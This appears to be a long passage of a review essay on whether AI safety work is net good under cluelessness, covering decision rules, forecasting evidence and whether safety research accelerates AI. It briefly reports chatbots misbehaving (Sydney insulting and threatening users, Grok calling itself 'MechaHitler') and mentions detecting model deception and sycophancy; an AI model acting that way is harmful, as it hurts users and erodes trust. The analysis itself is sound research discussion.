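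The money pump, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended in 2022, is a more serious argument. Suppose a legislator has the testing law with the extra clause that is certain to do 0.5 units of good. Maximality permits swapping that version for doing nothing, because the two are incomparable. It also permits swapping doing nothing for the plain law, because those are incomparable too. The legislator now has the plain law and has lost 0.5 units of good through two permitted swaps. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes people must decide at each step as if the earlier steps had never happened, which he finds much less plausible than his own premise. A legislator who remembers giving up the clause can refuse the second swap.

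Lewis and Carl Shulman think people make decisions with better results when they commit to precise numbers. DiGiovanni asks how anyone would measure "better". To average results over many past decisions, we have to assume that those decisions are the right guide to this one and choose how much weight to give each, which is the kind of precise assumption he disputes. Lewis also thinks that forecasters' success on hard political questions gives us some reason to trust guesses about which actions are better overall. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence, but he doesn't know how to weigh it against biases in which considerations people notice.

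His answer is convincing for the far future, where nobody can check the guesses, but less so for the next few years. If forecasters have done well on questions about companies and legislatures, that record is some evidence that they can predict how companies will respond to a testing law.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that some actions are obviously better for the world than others, so an argument that denies this must have a false premise, even if nobody can find it. Most people would respond this way to an argument that torturing one's family and giving $100 to a shrimp charity have incomparable consequences. DiGiovanni replies that nobody perceives total consequences directly. A belief about the total is only as good as the beliefs about the parts, and there are far too many parts for intuition to add up. Neither side has much to say that would persuade the other. But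 even if Chappell is right about torture, his reply doesn't help justify AI safety work, because it isn't obvious that a testing law is good for the world in total.

If precise guesses are legitimate, people can rank AI safety projects by expected value like anything else. But each guess is supposed to cover every consequence, including the strange ones, which is a lot to ask. DiGiovanni notes that several writers think reducing the risk of human extinction is still good when every consequence is counted, and he wants them to argue for this much more carefully.

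### Is ordinary life any different?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that people, because their minds are limited, face the same difficulties in much simpler decisions. Nobody has a precise model of what will happen if they change jobs, and everyone overlooks some of the possibilities. He asks why this should make us clueless about what is good for the world if it doesn't make us clueless about changing jobs.

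DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree, and that everyday comparisons usually come out the same however the missing details are filled in. Someone with a toothache can imagine the visit to the dentist in many different ways, and going is better than staying at home in nearly all of them. In his model, the verdict on AI safety research changed depending on how the details were filled in.

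This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but drawing it there concedes that cluelessness is a matter of degree. If so, our inability to judge an action's effects on the whole cosmos doesn't show that we can't judge its effects on three AI companies over five years. We have to look at each question separately. Ngo's reply therefore gives AI safety work a good deal of support at the narrowest scope but little at the widest.

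A related hope is that a movement can overcome its cluelessness by learning from its mistakes and gradually discovering more of the considerations it was missing. DiGiovanni thinks it's plausible that we could compare some actions if we had far more evidence and better concepts, though he expects this to be very hard. Nobody knows how much learning would be enough, or whether there is time for it before powerful AI arrives. Learning can also backfire, for example if the people a movement trains go on to build the technology it feared.

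Researchers could test how well lessons carry over. DiGiovanni suggests checking which forecasting methods work both in fields where people have often discovered considerations that overturned their conclusions and in fields where they rarely have. If learning does work, it favours AI safety projects that show results soon enough for someone to correct the next project.

### Thornley's coin

Elliott Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepts sets of probabilities but argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion still doesn't follow. Imagine you know so little about some claim, X, that your probabilities for it range from below 1% to above 99%. You can take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. You can also flip a fair coin to choose between the bets. The table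 shows the expected number of lives saved at three of these probabilities.

| Action | X has probability 0.5% | X has probability 50% | X has probability 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin between the two bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each bet is worth less than one life at one end of the probability range, so by DiGiovanni's standard you can't prefer either bet to saving one life for certain. But no probability in the range makes saving one life the best option. Thornley calls such an action nowhere-optimal. He thinks choosing it would plainly be wrong, which is a reason to doubt DiGiovanni's normative premise.

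With the coin, Thornley doesn't need that intuition. If *p* is the probability of X, the coin flip saves on average

½ × 100*p* + ½ × 100(1 − *p*) = 50 lives,

whatever *p* is. It is better than saving one life under every probability in the set, so even DiGiovanni should accept that you are justified in preferring it.

The example generalizes. By a theorem from game theory, for every nowhere-optimal action, some random mixture of other actions does better under every distribution. (The theorem assumes a finite number of actions and a set of distributions without gaps.) Nobody could find the right mixture for a real decision, so instead of randomizing, Thornley recommends avoiding nowhere-optimal actions and choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one distribution in the set. To find such an action, you take the probabilities you would give if forced to name them, and choose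 the action with the highest expected value.

Thornley's example of a nowhere-optimal action is giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. For $5 to be the best possible donation, it would have to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01, and no amount of reflection seems likely to show that. After a reader raised a problem, Thornley conceded that this test fails. An action is nowhere-optimal only if there is always something better, and if a cent makes no difference, giving $5 is neither better nor worse than giving $4.99 or $5.01. He instead asks whether reflection could show that an action is at least joint best of all available actions, which he admits is much harder to answer.

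Clifton admired the argument but had other doubts, because being best under one probability distribution gives an option very little support. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one distribution but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton would not let such weak support override other moral considerations. Thornley agrees that it needn't, because someone unsure which moral theory is right can also give weight to other theories.

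Clifton also doubts that anyone can tell whether a real action is best somewhere or nowhere, given how many options people have. The preference for the coin flip is also unstable. Before the flip, you are supposed to prefer it to saving one life for certain. Once the coin lands, you hold one of the two bets and no longer prefer that bet to saving one life for certain. Thornley accepts that this is odd, but points out that avoiding it means giving up one of the principles his argument relies on, each of which seems hard to deny.

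Thornley has probably shown that DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong as stated, since the coin flip is a clear case in which one action is better than another under every distribution. But if the only options are AI safety research and doing nothing, Thornley's rule permits both, because research is best under one set of inputs to DiGiovanni's model and doing nothing is best under the other.

A related idea may be more useful. Thornley credits Michael St. Jules with showing that a portfolio of projects can be better than doing nothing on every view of the world, even if no single project is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donation to safety research does 3 units of good if companies use the research carefully and 1 unit of harm if they use it to move faster. The same donation to a campaign for stricter rules does 1 unit of harm in the first situation and 3 units of good in the second.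 We may be clueless about each project alone, but a donor who splits the money equally does 1 unit of good either way. Both projects go ahead, so the donor avoids the regret that could follow from choosing one by coin flip. But the donor needs evidence that the two projects do harm in opposite circumstances.

### Better to a degree

Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, blames the cluelessness conclusion on the maximality rule. Suppose that, across a set of probability distributions, an action's expected effect ranges from adding a billionth of a second of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group of people. Because doing nothing is slightly better under one distribution, maximality permits either choice. If slightly better evidence rules out that distribution, maximality requires the action. Vinding finds it implausible that such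 weak evidence should settle the choice when the much stronger evidence before it had no effect.

He proposes that one action can be better than another to a degree. When neither is better under every distribution, he takes the interval of expected values for each action, subtracts one midpoint from the other, and divides by the sum of the half-widths:

degree to which A is better than B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B).

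If A's interval runs from −1 to 100 and B's from −100 to 1, the midpoints are 49.5 and −49.5, and both half-widths are 50.5. A is better to degree 99/101, or about 0.98, where 1 means fully better. The testing law, whose interval runs from −1 to +1.2, is better than doing nothing to a degree of only 0.09. Adding the clause that does 0.5 units of good raises this to 0.55, so the improvement changes how the law compares with doing nothing, which it didn't under maximality.

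Clifton showed that the ranking this formula gives two options can reverse when something neither option affects is added to both. Vinding replied with an example in which A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four distributions, and B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's interval is −1 to 1 and B's is −2 to 0, so A is better to degree 0.5. If we add to both options something neither affects, worth −1, −1, 1 and 1, A's values become 0, −2, 0 and 0, and B's become −1, −1, 1 and −1. The intervals have swapped, so B is now better to degree 0.5. Under this formula, whether to pass a testing law could depend on uncertainty about life in another galaxy, even though the law can't affect that galaxy.

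Vinding thinks this may be acceptable because we are comparing expectations about everything that happens, not just the part we change. He also presents the formula as one simple example of a graded rule, so another rule might avoid the problem. But it is up to defenders of graded comparison to produce one.

DiGiovanni worries that the intervals have no clear edges. In his model of AI safety research, the sign of the score depends on which guesses are included. If the model's first two totals, −0.0122 and +0.0058, are the ends of the interval, research scores −0.36 against doing nothing. Including the version in which a rogue AI's future is worth 0 raises the top of the interval to +0.0198 and the score to +0.24. Vinding replies that his degrees can also be vague, and that a vague degree near zero still leaves fewer cases undecided than maximality does. He would also compare the most promising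 strategy with the worst one anybody can think of, where the gap should be wide enough that unclear edges wouldn't matter.

Vinding's objection to maximality is strong, and one can accept it without the formula. If some graded rule works, people could support AI safety projects in proportion to the strength of the case for each. Vinding would first prioritize research into better estimates and building up money and skilled people for later use. He more tentatively suggests making future AI systems reliably cooperative, among other things. DiGiovanni doubts that saving resources avoids the problem, because it could also have large side effects on the future.

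### Bracketing

The remaining reply is to leave the total undecided and base the decision on a smaller group of effects. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2025) turn this common intuition into two exact rules. In the earlier choice between malaria nets and granting a sick child's wish, we can say that the nets are better for the children who would otherwise catch malaria and the child who would get the wish, taken together. If we are clueless about the effects on everybody else, we can set those effects aside and buy the nets.

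Under top-down bracketing, we look for groups of beneficiaries whose combined welfare we can compare between two actions, but to which we can't add anyone without becoming clueless. We prefer one action if it is better for every such group. Under bottom-up bracketing, we consider each beneficiary separately, set aside those for whom the better action is unclear, and add up the effects on the rest.

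The two rules can conflict. In this example from the debate, three people will have the following levels of welfare, depending on our choice and on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Action | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cat 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cat 10 |
| B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cat 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cat 0 |

A is certainly better for Ann. It is better for Ben only if the event has a probability above 2/3, and for Cat only if the probability is below 1/3, so we are clueless about whether A is better for Ben or for Cat. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets Ben and Cat aside and recommends A. But total welfare is 11 under A and 20 under B, whether or not the event happens. Top-down bracketing counts all three people together and recommends B, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing.

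The pseudonymous prizewinner defends the bottom-up rule. On this view, reasons to help come from individual people, and only Ann has a complaint if we choose wrongly. Neither Ben nor Cat could object to A, given what we know. One judge replied by using the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 if we chose B. A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, who would get nothing. The rule's verdict may therefore depend on how we identify people, which is awkward for a theory meant to respect them as individuals.

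Both rules have trouble with people who don't exist yet. Buying nets may be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and if we can't weigh these effects against each other, bracketing may fail even in the example that inspired it. Clifton thinks grouping effects by place and time would give us more guidance, because we could then set aside whole centuries, but places and times don't matter morally in the way people do.

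Top-down bracketing can also give conflicting verdicts for different groups. If people eat less meat, fewer farmed animals suffer, but the freed land may support more wild animals with miserable lives. The change is better for a group built around the farmed animals and worse for one built around the wild animals, so we still don't know whether to favour it. The rules can also rank three actions in a circle, with each better than the next, although Kollin and colleagues argue that this isn't a reason to reject the rules.

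A reader of *Bracketing cluelessness*, an informal introduction to the theory, complained that bracketing solves the problem by ignoring it. DiGiovanni has some sympathy with this, even as a co-author. He still cares about the effects he sets aside, so a verdict from bracketing feels less urgent to him than one based on the total effects. The bottom-up rule's defender replies that we already ignore distant effects when they cancel in expectation, even though they may turn out to be enormous. This is a good reply to the complaint, but bracketing is still incomplete as a theory. It doesn't yet have a full account of how to use it when people make a series of decisions and learn between them.

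If some version succeeds, it will usually favour causes whose benefits arrive soon and go to identifiable people or animals, such as malaria nets. AI safety work isn't excluded, but its backers could no longer justify it as longtermists usually do, by appealing to the vast number of people who might live in the future. They could appeal instead to people alive today, who would die if an AI catastrophe happened within their lifetimes, but they would also have to count what those people lose if safety measures delay a medicine. And they would need evidence that the work makes a catastrophe less likely, because if it might just as well speed one up, we are clueless about its effects on the living too.

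## How well can people forecast the effects of policies and technologies?

People who back an AI safety project have to decide before they can see what it does, so their evidence that it will make a catastrophe less likely is partly a forecast. Forecasters might be asked about an event, such as whether a certain AI company will move abroad within a year; about an effect, such as how much a testing law adds to the chance of that move; or about value, such as whether the world is worse off if the company goes. They have a long record on events, a short one on effects, and none on value, where no outcome ever settles the answer.

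### Events in the coming months

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected experts' predictions for about two decades and found that on average they were little better than chance. In a later tournament for the American intelligence agencies, he and his colleagues found volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, who did far better and kept doing so.

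Researchers can rank forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model they had tested. Superforecasters did modestly better.

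That gap has since closed or nearly closed. In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and a large field of AI bots. A typical question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on other questions and compared their combined forecasts with those of the professionals. The bots scored −1.25, where 0 is a tie, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which was not distinguishable from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best bots.

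In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion using the institute's own benchmark. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result, partly because the institute last polled its superforecasters in 2024 and had to extrapolate how they would do now. Some of the benchmark's questions also come with a current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. People and machines may therefore be level on these questions partly because both can copy the market. An analyst forecasting how one company will respond to a testing law will rarely have a market price to copy.

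Still, good forecasts about the next few months have become cheap. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One such system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. He works with the firm that built it, but the Metaculus scores support his view that AI forecasters are now close to the best human forecasters. A funder who could once pay for only a handful of forecasts can now get answers to hundreds of questions about what companies, rivals and legislatures are likely to do.

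### Events years ahead

A ten-year forecast can't be scored until ten years have passed, so there are few tests of whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to longer periods. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, warned that superforecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Tournaments select people who do well on questions that resolve soon, where it is usually right to assume that things will stay roughly as they are.

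The most ambitious attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to Hadshar, 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes, with incentives to write persuasive arguments. Their forecasts about AI did not converge. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. It is too early to score those forecasts, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have resolved. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

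Experts and superforecasters now agree much more closely on timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

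Those median forecasts come with a lot of uncertainty. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a spread of 26 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

The predicted dates may also be too late. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months left in the year, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The year before, the median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According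 to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, which it then did.

Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasts about AI. But he says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A single mistaken belief about the speed of progress would produce all of these errors, so they aren't independent and may amount to one mistake. That mistake is a problem for anyone judging AI safety work, because many of the suspected side effects involve the speed of AI development.

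Forecasters can avoid waiting decades by looking for earlier events that bear on the long-term question. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, which are sets of questions about nearer events, chosen for how much the answers would change a forecaster's estimate of the risk from AI. Forecasters can use these trees to decide which events to watch for, but they still have to judge what each event would imply about the risk.

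### What an intervention would change

There is some good evidence that experts can predict effects measured in experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested 15 ways of paying or encouraging people to work harder at a dull typing task, and asked academic experts to predict how well each would work. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank and citations were unrelated to accuracy.

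Experts have done worse outside experiments. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Igor Grossmann and colleagues gave 86 teams of social scientists past data on trends such as political polarization and life satisfaction, and asked for monthly forecasts over the next year. On average, the teams' forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as extending the trend, or the combined guesses of the public. The teams forecast social trends rather than the effects of a policy, so the results don't directly test foresight about interventions. But a testing law operates in that changing society, among companies that respond to it and to one another, and these conditions are very different from those of a typing task.

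To forecast the effect of a law, a forecaster has to compare the world with it and the world without it, and only one of those worlds will exist. The usual method is a conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines this as a set of forecasts, one for each value of some condition, such as future temperatures under several pollution scenarios. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this method with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how AI progress and society would change under several hypothetical developments.

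Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a company will move abroad if a testing law passes, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The law passes and the company stays. The 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, but the 10% forecast can't be scored because the law passed. The forecaster would have received the same score after putting 70% there instead, which would have implied that the law makes the company less likely to move. A forecast can also affect which of the two estimates can be checked. If the legislature drops the law because it believes the 40% forecast, nobody will find out whether the company would have left under the law.

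With many laws, researchers could score forecasts of what happens if a law passes against the laws that passed, and forecasts of what happens if it fails against those that failed. But even perfectly accurate conditional forecasts may not measure a law's effects. In Alexander's example, American voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a Democratic win predicts a bad economy without causing one. The same can happen with a testing law. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, dangerous and calm years are equally common, and legislatures are more likely to act in dangerous ones.

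| | Chance that the law passes | Chance of a serious accident with the law | Chance of a serious accident without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous year | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Calm year | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The law makes accidents less likely in both kinds of year. But 80% of the laws pass in dangerous years, so the chance of an accident given that the law passes is

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%,

while the chance given that it fails is

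0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%.

A forecaster who reported 33% and 18% would be correct, but a reader who took the difference as the law's effect would wrongly conclude that the law had backfired. Averaged over the two kinds of year, the law causes a fall from 30% to 22.5%.

The obvious remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for dangerous years and calm ones. Alexander points out that allowing for ten such background conditions, each with two possible values, would take 1,024 forecasts. It would be absurd to ask a person for that many, but an AI system could produce them. At least one company already tries something similar, although nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also helps only with conditions that somebody has thought of. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than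 on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters.

Researchers have found two partial ways to score forecasts of effects. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) uses one of them to study five past policy changes to the crowdsourced fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. A statistical model, fitted to activity before each change, estimates what would have happened without it. Comparing that estimate with actual activity gives the answers to 40 questions about whether something rose, fell or stayed within 20%. Twelve people and several AI models made forecasts from the same material. The method is limited because the answers are estimates, and because 40 questions about five changes provide much less information than questions about 40 separate policies would.

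The other way is to use a world that researchers can run twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. Researchers save a game, change one thing, and let both versions play on, so they can see what happens with and without the change. This solves the scoring problem completely. In the setup described in the paper's November version, the game's own AI plays all five civilizations. It is less clear how far skill at forecasting the game carries over to the real world, where the rules change and governments read the forecasts. Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast overall, but that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in both.

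### Whether the change is good

Even if forecasters could reliably predict how a testing law would change companies' behaviour, someone would still have to judge whether the change was good, and people who agree about what will happen may still disagree about that. In the 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same date for AGI, but 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

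Part of the dispute over cluelessness is about how much forecasting records can tell us about such judgements. Stefan Schubert made the optimistic case in a 2022 post, *Against cluelessness: pockets of predictability*. He argued that the future can be mostly unpredictable and still contain some parts that people can foresee, and that those who want to do good can concentrate on these parts. The Metaculus results show that people can foresee some things a few months ahead. In a 2021 online discussion, *What should we call the other problem of cluelessness?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt guessed that better forecasting would be a small part of the answer, and Schubert agreed that it shouldn't be the main strategy.

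DiGiovanni gives superforecasters' successes little weight here, because a question such as how long the war in Ukraine will last depends on familiar human behaviour, unlike the long-run effects of an AI regulation. An estimate of total value also combines many estimates, so small errors can compound. If a total is the product of five factors, each of which could be 1.5 times too high or too low, the total could be wrong by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, in either direction.

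DiGiovanni adds that the relevant probabilities are often tiny. Someone choosing whether to promote a particular safety test has to compare the chance that it prevents an AI takeover with the chance that it causes one, and he knows of no evidence that people can estimate such rare effects precisely. He also notes that superforecasters' estimates of AI risk differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate. If they had properly accounted for all the main mechanisms in their intuitive judgments, he would expect them to agree more.

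Forecasts about the next year avoid most of these problems, but they are useful for choosing a project only if they cover the effects that could make the project harmful. A funder might be 95% sure that three AI companies will adopt a safety technique by next summer and still have little idea whether they will use it to make their models safer or to release them sooner.

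## Does AI safety work speed up AI development?

Acceleration means that more capable AI is built sooner. It worries people who work on AI safety because it leaves less time to make the technology safe. Their own work could cause it by making models more useful, fixing faults that would have delayed a release, revealing how models work, giving developers tests to aim at, or drawing people and money into the field. The most thoroughly argued example is a training method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

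### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of a model's outputs they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one rates highly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards harder techniques, in which AI systems would help people judge work too complicated for them to judge alone. His team improved RLHF until it seemed ready for use in products, and some of his colleagues began to use it that way. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

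Some people in AI safety thought this work had done more harm than good. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replied that companies would have developed the method anyway once it mattered commercially, and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also expected safety researchers to speed up the field only slightly by accident, because they are a small part of it and aren't trying to speed it up. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

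He also doubted that a delay would have helped much. If researchers had held the method back, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. He expects most useful safety research to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, which would make a week of delay in 2018 much less valuable than a week of delay at that stage.

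Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He attributed at least half of that effect to feedback training, because he saw little other difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other company that had set up the same kind of training.

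Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so another $10 billion would raise it by 2% to 5%. Christiano thought that a lasting increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected this money to go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much fiercer race. If feedback training accounts for half of the effect, it brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks on his estimate.

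A prominent defender and a prominent critic disagreed about whether safety work had sped up AI development by days or by weeks, but neither thought it was years. Both were guessing in early 2023, before anyone knew how much investment ChatGPT would attract.

There is some evidence on how much the training itself mattered. OpenAI trained one model to imitate its own best-rated outputs and a later one with the full method, and Christiano saw only modest differences between them. Then, in February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot nicknamed Sydney that insulted and threatened its users. Microsoft had apparently trained it without the full method, and Habryka took its behavior as a sign that companies couldn't sell a chatbot without that training. Others replied that Sydney also repeated itself in ways that older models without feedback training did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained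 it badly. Habryka's more careful suggestion was that the method does little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and that companies care mostly about the bad ones when deciding whether to release a product.

Habryka also thought the method's defenders were being inconsistent. As he remembered it, they used to say that the work was valuable because it might not happen without them. If so, they couldn't later excuse it by saying that someone else would have done it. Christiano answered that he had always expected companies to adopt the method eventually, and that doing it early gave researchers a head start on the harder techniques. But he conceded that those techniques needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. The head start was therefore worth less than he had hoped, because researchers could have waited.

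If this was a harm, Habryka foresaw it. He says he had argued for two years that the method would remove an obstacle to selling language models, though he says he may be misremembering some details. Like Zhu in the warning about the sparrows, Habryka explained how the harm would occur, but Zhu could point to what sparrows eat. A company could have checked Habryka's claim only by offering the public chatbots trained both ways, and by then it would already have released the product.

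### Fixing the faults that delay a release

Wei Dai (2025) turned this worry into a general argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Company leaders and governments can see some safety problems, and are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while those problems look unsolved. Other problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders will release the system without solving them. Solving a visible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. One of Dai's examples of a hidden problem is that philosophers haven't settled what morality requires, so nobody knows what values a very powerful AI system should follow.

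In an invented example, a company needs three years to solve the visible problems with its system and will release it as soon as they are solved. Other researchers need two and a half years to solve a hidden problem. If outsiders help the company finish in two years, it releases the system six months before anyone has solved the hidden problem. If they instead convince the company's leaders that the hidden problem is real, the company will wait until that problem is solved too. This is why Dai thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

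The argument depends on leaders holding back systems with visible faults. One commenter doubted that they do, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release faulty systems anyway, fixing a visible fault makes the system safer without bringing its release forward.

The record is mixed on whether companies hold back flawed chatbots. Microsoft released Sydney despite its faults. But before ChatGPT, Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from the general public, partly because executives feared that its mistakes would damage the company's reputation. Feedback training reduces that kind of mistake, so Dai's mechanism could have operated here. It is less clear that leaders would wait years for a solution to a problem that threatened everyone but didn't embarrass the company.

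Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't improve something because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the usual argument against speeding up AI has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. He took more seriously a reply he drew from Christiano's defence, that researchers may have to solve visible problems first to learn how to solve hidden ones. Some problems are also only partly visible, and working on them can be a good way to get others to notice them.

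Dai doesn't estimate the size of the effect. It should be largest when a single fault is holding up a release and the company couldn't fix it quickly by itself. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix such faults, so outside help may often save them only a little time.

### Publishing how models work

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out, part by part, how a neural network (the kind of program behind modern AI) produces its outputs. Many hope to detect deception this way. But people who understand a machine better can often improve it, and Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan looked for cases where this had happened in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023).

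They knew of no attempt to make a network easier to understand that had also made it more capable. But they found two papers, both on improving models, whose authors confirmed drawing on Anthropic's research into induction heads. Induction heads are parts of a network that detect when a sequence from earlier in a text recurs and predict that it will continue as it did before. Interpretability tools could also speed up development by helping engineers see sooner whether a change to a model has worked.

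H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos, was one of the designs that had prompted their article. In a discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan said that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to the best models. That is a little less reassuring now, because H3 led to a design called Mamba, and companies including Nvidia and IBM have since released models that combine Mamba with the standard design. Those aren't the most capable models, though, and it's hard to say how much the original insight contributed.

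Hobbhahn and Chan warn against being too reassured by the record so far. Interpretability may have done little for capabilities because it doesn't work very well yet, in which case it has done little for safety either, and better tools would probably help both. Most of the effect, good or bad, is also likely to come from a few publications, so a researcher who has published five minor findings without doing harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

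The researchers consulted disagreed about how much interpretability research speeds up AI development and what to do about it. Lucius Bushnaq thought that anyone who understood models well enough to detect deception reliably would probably also find ways to make them much more capable. Neel Nanda cared more about which research people choose to do than about whether they publish it, and opposed secrecy because the field needs to get better at interpretability. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques for making models easier to interpret also make them perform worse, which is a reason to expect that those techniques won't speed up development much.

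The evidence that interpretability helps developers is stronger if the term includes work outside safety research. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts credits long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others, with numerous fundamental improvements. But he includes informal analysis by people who were trying to build better models. His examples show that developers benefit from understanding their models, but not that safety researchers provided that understanding.

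### Tests that become targets

A safety test can speed up AI development if companies train their models to do well on it and doing well mostly takes general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined how many safety tests mostly measure general ability. They took dozens of language models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used a statistical method to reduce each model's results to a single capability score. Then they measured how closely this score tracked the models' results on safety tests.

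Scores on many of the safety tests closely tracked models' general capabilities. More capable models did better on a popular test of truthfulness and on tests of moral knowledge. Tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not follow this pattern. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

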